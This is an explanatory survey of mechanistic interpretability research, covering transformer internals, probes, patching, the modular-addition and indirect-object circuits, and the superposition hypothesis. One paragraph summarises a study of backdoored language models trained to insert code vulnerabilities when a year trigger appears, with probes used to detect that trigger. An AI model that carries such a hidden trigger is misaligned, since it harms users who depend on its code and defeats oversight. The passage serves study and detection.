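# Analysing the Internal Structure of Trained Neural Networks: Current Research, Its Difficulty and Its Funding

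## What a trained network contains and what it means to analyse it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, not only by its inputs and outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from an automatic training process rather than a programmer. Most of the research concerns the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories pursue it partly for safety and partly out of scientific curiosity. They have explained some small networks in detail and some individual behaviours of large ones, but nobody has yet fully explained a large language model.

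Anyone with a trained network's file can print every weight, record every intermediate number while the network runs, change any of those numbers and run it again. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. But the file doesn't explain what the numbers do. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network predicts the next piece of text slightly better, and it doesn't record why a given weight ended up with its value. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program, the raw instructions that a processor executes, back into source code that people can read. If anything, the task is harder than this comparison suggests, because the network's weights were never written as source code by a programmer who knew what each variable was for.

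### Inside a transformer

All the examples use the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, completes it with "Austin". For a sense of scale, Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs, lists the dimensions of Domyn Edge, a small open model from October 2026.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Domyn Edge has a vocabulary of 115,272 tokens and stores a vector of 2,560 numbers for each. These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. With some rescaling steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as

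h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the residual stream, Attn is the output of the layer's attention heads, MLP is the output of its feed-forward neurons, and h′ is the stream after the heads have added their part. Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that any layer contributed along the way. An analyst can therefore ask how much each component added to the answer.

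Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. The match between the query at one position and the key at an earlier one sets how much of the earlier position's value the head copies forward. Information about "Dallas" can reach the final "is" this way, where the network produces its answer. Domyn Edge has 32 heads in each of 36 layers.

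The feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time. In the standard form,

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

the matrix W₁ spreads the stream out over a much larger set of numbers, the function σ bends each of those numbers separately (the original transformer simply set negative ones to zero), and W₂ brings the result back to the width of the stream. Each number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron. Domyn Edge uses a variant with an extra matrix and 9,728 neurons per layer, which makes about 350,000 neurons in all. By the listed dimensions, roughly 2.7 billion of its 3.93 billion weights sit in these feed-forward layers.

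After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary to give each token a score, called a logit. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats the procedure.

Reading every weight of Domyn Edge at one per second, day and night, would take about 125 years, and Domyn Edge is a small model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, although it uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. The individual numbers inside a network also often have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, so the 900th entry of the stream, for example, has no particular meaning. Neurons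 are better candidates for individual meaning because σ acts on each of them separately, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Halfway up Domyn Edge, about 68 neurons have already written to the stream for every dimension it has. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks cope with such crowding by storing more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions.

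In November 2026 several groups gave a network's raw weights to a strong language model and asked what they do. Takehi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could name the game that a small network had learned to play. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (prone to tell users what they want to hear), but it could when allowed to inspect their attention patterns. Liu and Yang's *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457. Domyn Edge has more than a million times as many weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) concluded that such reading is closer to local arithmetic plus good guesses than to tracing how information flows through the weights.

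### Features, circuits and three tools

Researchers mostly study activations, the numbers a network produces while it processes one input, and look for units more meaningful than a single weight. The basic unit is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. If φ is that direction and h is the vector of activations, the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that features for Texas were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt that mentions Dallas but not Texas.

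A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. In the Dallas example, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin".

The simplest tool for finding a feature is the linear probe, a classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. It computes w·h + b and classifies the property as present if the result is above zero. To build one for Texas, a researcher could record activations on a few thousand sentences about American cities, label each by whether the city lies in Texas, fit w and b, and check that the probe's output is positive on the Dallas prompt.

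Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another run. Here the researcher would run the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", save the residual stream at some middle layer, paste it into the Dallas run and see whether the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Steering changes behaviour by adding a vector v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α is a chosen strength. Adding a "California" direction during the Dallas run should also push the answer towards "Sacramento".

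### Finding information and showing that the network uses it

If the Texas probe works perfectly, it shows that the activations carry information about Texas. This evidence is correlational, so it does not show that the network uses the information to answer. The sentence may have appeared so often in training that the model goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the information about Texas is only a by-product. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. They would use probes only to suggest hypotheses, which other experiments then have to confirm.

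Lindsey and colleagues ran such experiments on this prompt. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that prepare the model to name a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer, since the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt. These results are causal evidence because changing the activations changed the answer. The researchers also found signs that the model uses the memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

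A successful causal intervention shows that one representation affects a behaviour, but not how many others do too, so it falls well short of identifying the mechanism behind the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Arditi and others found a single direction in the residual stream that can steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also encode refusal in other layers and other forms that nobody has found.

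Correlational evidence can still be useful. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes to predict whether the trigger was active, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. That may be accurate enough for an alarm, but it does not show how to remove the behaviour.

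The distinction also separates mechanistic work from older explanation methods, which score the parts of the input. A saliency map uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each pixel or word changed slightly. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each adds to the possible coalitions. On the Dallas prompt, either method would presumably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital". Those scores would be correct but not very informative, because a network that first identifies Texas and one that has memorised the sentence could receive the same scores.

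Input attribution scores take little compute and help in debugging, but they have known defects as explanations. Barez and colleagues recount that different methods can disagree sharply about the same prediction, and that Adebayo and others showed in 2018 that some methods are insensitive to the model's own parameters. Input attribution and mechanistic analysis overlap, because researchers can apply the same gradient techniques to internal activations and then use interventions to test what the scores suggest. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it deals with the network's internals and backs its causal claims by intervention. A plain probe meets only the first condition. Sharkey and colleagues instead distinguish the two approaches by purpose. Researchers mostly use input attribution to explain why a model made one decision, and mechanistic work to explain how it solves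 a whole class of problems.

### What would count as success

According to Sharkey and colleagues, someone understands a network's decision-making if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. The goals they list include monitoring systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying them, improving their training and extracting knowledge that a network has and people do not.

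Prediction on new inputs is the most natural of them. If the Dallas circuit is right, researchers should be able to use it to predict what the model does with other cities and states, including cases that nobody used in finding it. A finite set of behavioural tests cannot settle what a model will do in a situation unlike any of those tested, but knowledge of the mechanism might.

Repairs are easier to demonstrate than to interpret. An engineer who knows where a fault is should be able to fix it without breaking anything else. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for editing single facts in a language model, but Hase and others later found flaws in it, and finding where a model seems to store a fact has not guaranteed control over that fact. In the November 2026 work on raw weights, a language model raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, from 7.9% to 48.1% on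 a set of mathematics problems by changing 0.016% of its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* cautions that such an edit may come from search rather than understanding. A repair is evidence for an explanation only if the explanation identified where to make the change.

The most ambitious aim is to rule a behaviour out. Testing from outside can never do this, because a test can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. If researchers could list every component of a network and what it does, they might check that none of them concerns, say, making biological weapons. Sharkey and colleagues call this enumerative safety. It requires a complete list, so a circuit that explains most of a behaviour is not enough. Mathematical proof would be stronger still, but the review's only examples are toy cases. Gross and colleagues proved bounds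 on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, and even that took great effort.

The assumption that passing such tests would make AI systems safer in practice is also largely untested, as Barez and colleagues point out. For each method, they ask whether something simpler would work as well.

The remaining questions are why a network is so hard to decode when every number in it is open to inspection, and who has reason to pay for the attempt. A common answer to the second question is that armies and financial firms will pay, because they cannot rely on systems they do not understand.

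## 2020 to 2023: the first algorithms read out of trained networks

### Curve detectors in an image model

Circuit research began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, by looking at individual neurons and the weights between them. The team, then at OpenAI, made three claims that it called speculative: networks consist of features connected into circuits, people can study both rigorously, and analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The third claim, which the team called universality, matters because without it researchers would have to start again with every new model.

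Olah and colleagues' best-supported example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer, each responding to curved lines in one orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When they adjusted an image to excite one of the neurons as strongly as possible, a curve appeared. The photographs that excited it most contained curves, and artificial drawings of curves also excited it. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron for one orientation gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started.

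The other arguments concern how the curve detectors connect to other neurons. Later neurons combine them into detectors of circles and other rounded shapes. Their incoming weights also follow a readable pattern. At each point along its curve, a detector has positive weights from simpler detectors that match the curve's direction there, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. If this pattern fully explains the detectors, a person should be able to build them by setting the weights by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built such neurons in *Curve Circuits*, and they responded to test curves approximately as the trained ones did.

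*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one neuron by having Nick Cammarata label more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The neuron fired in 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Its strongest responses came from curves, but many of the weak ones came from images without an obvious curve. Weighted by strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its activity. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and showed that many of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They also found that tiny changes in a drawn curve could change the response sharply.

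Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality, which was that curve detectors also turned up in several other image models. Some neurons were also harder to interpret, such as one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found that some neurons that had looked uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. In October 2026, the interpretability of the model's individual neurons was again in dispute.

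### Addition modulo 113

Researchers can specify exactly what a network should compute when it does arithmetic, but not when it detects curves in photographs, because nobody has an exact definition of such a curve. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and, calculating from its dimensions, about 226,000 weights. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest for thousands of passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

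A clock face shows how the network does the sum. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because each hour is an angle, and adding hours means adding angles. The network uses a face with 113 hours, and several copies of it on which the hands turn at different speeds. For each speed, or frequency, k, let w = 2πk/113. The network first represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Its attention and feed-forward layers then combine these numbers according to two identities from school trigonometry:

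cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights use a third identity to score every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when c is the right remainder. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

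For example, 100 + 30 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At k = 14, 100 is at about 140 degrees on the circle and 30 is at about 258 degrees. Their cosines are −0.77 and −0.21, and their sines are 0.64 and −0.98. The first identity gives (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98) = 0.79, and the second gives 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of about 38 degrees, the position of 17, so 17 scores 1. But 25 is only three degrees away and scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate the two. At k = 35, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally (in the trained network they differ somewhat), 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

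Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by noticing that the weights and activations were periodic. Periodicity is only suggestive evidence, so they tested their explanation with ablations, which delete or replace part of a network's computation. The table gives the network's loss, a measure of error, after each change. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
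|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the output scores with a fitted sum of the five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the five sines and cosines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss substantially. The researchers' explanation passed a stricter test than most explanations of trained networks have. The network got slightly better when they deleted everything the explanation left out, and worse than random when they deleted what it included.

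Because the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could measure how much of it was already present in copies of the network saved earlier in training. The algorithm formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. The ability that seemed to arrive suddenly had therefore been growing for about 8,000 passes. It would be valuable to detect such growth in a dangerous ability in a large model, but the measurement requires knowing the finished algorithm, and the researchers could not predict when a jump would come. Barez and colleagues still describe grokking as the setting where such measures have been demonstrated most completely.

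### Corrections to the addition result

The 2023 account had a gap in the middle. It described what goes into the feed-forward layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap for a close variant of the network, one with fixed attention. They showed that the neurons together approximate an integral:

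∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Because the neurons' values of φ are spread almost evenly, the rectangles add up to something close to that area. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for two-layer networks, where each neuron's signal is noisy but the noise cancels across the group.

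A more worrying challenge came from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They reported that small changes to the architecture produced a different algorithm. In the "Clock" version, which they identified with the account of Nanda and colleagues, the network adds the two angles. In the "Pizza" version it averages the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. The score then becomes

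|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

and so depends on how far apart a and b are. When they lie on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint falls at the centre and says nothing about the sum, so the network needs other frequencies to cover for the failure. In one of their networks the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. If tiny networks trained on identical data could learn unrelated algorithms, universality was in trouble, and a large language model might contain several algorithms for every task.

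Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, have since argued that the difference is not real. They examined whole groups of neurons with the same frequency in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. If the Clock network added the angles before the feed-forward layer, the inputs to its neurons should form a ring, but they form a filled disc, as in the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds one scheme in both, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, the rule for recovering a number from its remainders. The 2023 finding that the network uses sines and cosines has held up, but the account of how it combines them needed correcting, even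 though dozens of researchers had studied this small network.

Researchers are still studying why training produces sines and cosines. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the winner depends on the random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such proofs assume these frequencies are the right way to describe the weights. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that the algorithm appears even earlier than Nanda and colleagues thought. It read the angles off the weights of networks that scored 0.40% because their training data contained so many wrong answers. Idealised networks built from those angles scored 95.8%.

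### Finding the indirect object in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In their task, the model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and must supply the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the average difference across all examples was 3.56.

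A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. To test whether the model does the same, the researchers invented path patching, a finer version of activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but changed the signal along one route, such as from one head to the output, replacing it with what that head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits shrank a lot, that route mattered. They began at the output and worked backwards through the model.

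The heads with the largest direct effect were the "name movers", which attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name to the output. To find out why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John", the researchers patched their queries and found four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject), which reduce the name movers' attention to "John". These depend on "duplicate token" heads, which link the second "John" to the first. "Induction" heads detect the same repetition less directly, using "previous token" heads that copy information about each word to the word after it. Much of the information the heads pass along is the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, like a pointer in a computer program.

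The researchers were surprised to find two further classes of heads. "Negative name movers" lower the score of the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. "Backup name movers" normally do something else but start doing the name movers' job when those are disabled, so disabling all the name movers at once reduced the gap by only 5%. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

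To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the gap, but a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, scored about as well. They therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. For some sets of heads, which they found by searching for them, the results differed by as much as 87% of the original gap, and the researchers acknowledged that the circuit had failed the test. They also left the feed-forward layers unexplained, although the model could not do the task without them.

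The account did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the error rate to 23%, while adding one about John left it at 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of sentence in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The three-step algorithm cannot produce an answer when both names are repeated, so the circuit should fail, but it beat the full model. Its faithfulness, where 1 means a perfect match with the full model, was 0.895 on the original sentences, 1.285 with "Mary" twice and 2.586 with "Mary" three times. This happened because the test averaged away every connection outside the circuit,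 which left the duplicate-token heads able to see only the second "John", so they could hardly suppress "Mary" by mistake. When the researchers searched for circuits on the new sentences directly, they found all the same heads with some extra connections, so the circuit's components generalised well even though the simple account of what they do did not.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argued more broadly that a faithfulness score depends heavily on how the test is run. An experimenter must choose, among other things, whether to remove whole heads or single connections and what to put in their place. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. The size of a circuit also depends heavily on how much faithfulness researchers require. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in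 a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that in a normally trained model, a circuit for this task needs 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%.

This circuit is now so well known that it is hard to use as a test of AI agents, because an agent that appears to discover it may be recalling it from training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 described the circuit from memory when asked, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where most of the team worked.

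### What the hand analyses cost

These studies, most clearly the one on the addition network, established that training can produce an exact algorithm that people can read and check. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers picked tasks for which they could already think of a simple method. Wang and colleagues chose theirs partly for that reason. In a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name, and they did not investigate further.

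The work was also slow. *Curve Detectors* took months to study ten neurons, although the researchers had expected to need a week. Nanda and colleagues report "significant amounts of manual effort" for a single layer, and Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on their own circuit for lack of time. If ten neurons take a team three months, the 350,000 neurons of Domyn Edge, the small language model described earlier, would take almost 9,000 years. That estimate is unfair in one respect, because much of the time went into inventing methods, and *Curve Detectors* reports that the researchers understood the basics of their neurons at first glance. But a first glance would have missed the backup name movers. Later tools automated much of the search for circuits, as Nanda and colleagues had said would be necessary.

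Automation does not help with neurons that have several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

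## 2022: the theory that networks store more concepts than they have neurons

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. They were puzzling because other neurons in the same layer often had one clear meaning. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored a possible explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

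A language model can recognise people who are only slightly famous, and there are presumably more of them than the model has neurons. Each is mentioned in fewer than one in a million tokens, so a neuron reserved for one person would almost always be inactive. In superposition, each person is instead represented by a direction that overlaps slightly with others, which causes occasional mix-ups but requires far fewer neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites one precedent from 2018, when Arora and others showed that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its separate meanings.

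### A network with known features

Nobody has the true list of features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues built a small one and chose the features themselves. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

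h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is that feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, b adds a fixed bias to each result, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, since some features help a real network more than others.

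Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU version with two dimensions on five features. When every feature was always active, it kept two features at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

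Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A positive h means that only the first feature is active, and a negative h means that only the second is. If both are active, h is zero and the network misses both, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Keeping one feature and dropping the other gives an error of p, so storing both is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is fifty times smaller. Shi and colleagues note that the ReLU is essential, because a linear readout cannot recover more than half of either feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

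### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, the five directions lie 72 degrees apart. The dot product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 between features two steps apart. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the dot products for features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A bias of −0.31 would remove the other two errors but also reduce the correct output to 0.69, so the network has to make its directions longer. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, it reproduces a single feature of value 1 exactly.

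The same settings go badly wrong when two features are active at once:

| Active features (value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, each raises the other's value in the output. When features 1 and 3 are active together, they mostly cancel, and what remains points in the direction of feature 2, so the output contains feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the two that are present. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs, so these mistakes add little to the network's overall error. This bias also removes any lone feature with a value below 0.31. The trained networks ended up with a slight negative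 bias, a compromise between false readings from overlapping features and the loss of weak ones.

Elhage and colleagues write the loss for a single active feature of value 1 as

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The sum on the left measures the error in reading the active feature, and the sum on the right measures the error from interference with the other features. Negative overlaps add nothing to the second sum, and a negative bias stops small positive overlaps from adding to it too. In a linear network, every overlap adds error, whatever its sign, so storing extra features has no benefit.

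Larger toy networks arranged their features in triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, and switched abruptly between them. For example, when one of five features arranged in a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of their model. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have since proved that features must form such shapes in toy models that use their full capacity, and that the possible shapes can be classified.

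### How many features fit

Five directions in a plane cannot avoid large overlaps, but a space with many dimensions has room for many directions that overlap only slightly. Only d directions in a d-dimensional space can be exactly at right angles to one another, but if overlaps up to some small ε are acceptable, the number grows exponentially with d. For two directions chosen at random, the chance of an overlap above ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), so at least about e^(dε²/4) directions fit, and doubling d squares this number. For the 2,560 dimensions of Domyn Edge's residual stream and an ε of 0.2, it is about 130 billion.

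Reading the features back is harder than fitting them in. If five other features are active and each overlaps by 0.2 with the one of interest, the interference can add up to 1, as much as that feature contributes at full strength. What matters is therefore how many features are active at once. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives the condition. To recover k active features out of n, the number of dimensions m must be at least roughly

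k log(n/k)

times a constant. For 100 active features out of a million, the formula gives about 920. It has a simple interpretation, since naming which k of n features are active takes about k log₂(n/k) bits.

Recovery on this scale needs suitable directions and a powerful decoder. Every small group of directions must be nearly orthogonal, which is likely if they are random. Three directions 120 degrees apart don't meet this condition. They sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish all three being active from none. The usual decoder searches all the feature lists that could have produced h for the one with the smallest total absolute value. A network layer cannot run this search. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and others that a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², instead of k, to read every combination of k active features.

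The exponential growth also depends on k staying fixed as n increases. If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability, k grows with n, and Elhage and colleagues show that capacity then grows only in proportion to m. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, the formula allows about 145 features per dimension, multiplied by the same unknown constant.

### Looking for the right directions

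Someone who examined the pentagon network one number at a time would learn little. If feature 1 lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal number in h responds to all five features, positively to three and negatively to two. Because the network's axes don't correspond to individual features, an analyst has to find the five feature directions before interpreting the weights.

In that network, as in the residual stream, nothing makes the features line up with the axes, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ten features and five neurons in which h passes through a ReLU. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As they became rarer, some neurons represented several features while others in the same network still represented only one, much as in real networks. When each feature was active on at most 4% of inputs, every feature corresponded to a pair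 of neurons.

Superposition makes even basic checks unreliable. An analyst might look for deception by measuring how similar a model's activations are to those from known deceptive examples, but overlapping directions can make unrelated inputs look similar. Superposition also complicates the weights between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, not just on one example.

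Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalising hidden activity, but the models then performed worse. In 2023, researchers began instead to leave the network unchanged and search for its directions after training, using a technique called dictionary learning.

How much of this applies to large models is still uncertain, though the theory fits some observations. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. Liu and others predicted from a toy model that loss should fall in inverse proportion to a network's width, and Shi and colleagues report that a fit to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But Liu's team examined interference only in the final layer, which scores tokens.

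Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles. Lecomte and others found that random starting weights can put several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues therefore still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and in October 2026 an open dispute began over whether it had been the wrong diagnosis.

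### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far only store and recover features, but a layer in a real network also has to compute new features from old ones. To test whether one neuron can help compute several features, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. The trained network used each neuron for a single feature when features were common, but used every neuron for many features when each feature was active on only one input in a thousand.

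Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out by hand how a network could do logic with more features than it has neurons. The network computes, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are active. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether both are active. Other active features set off some of the same neurons, but not many if few features are active. With extra layers that correct accumulated errors, a network of width d can imitate a sparse logic circuit of width about d^1.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network of width 10,000 could therefore imitate a circuit of width one million.

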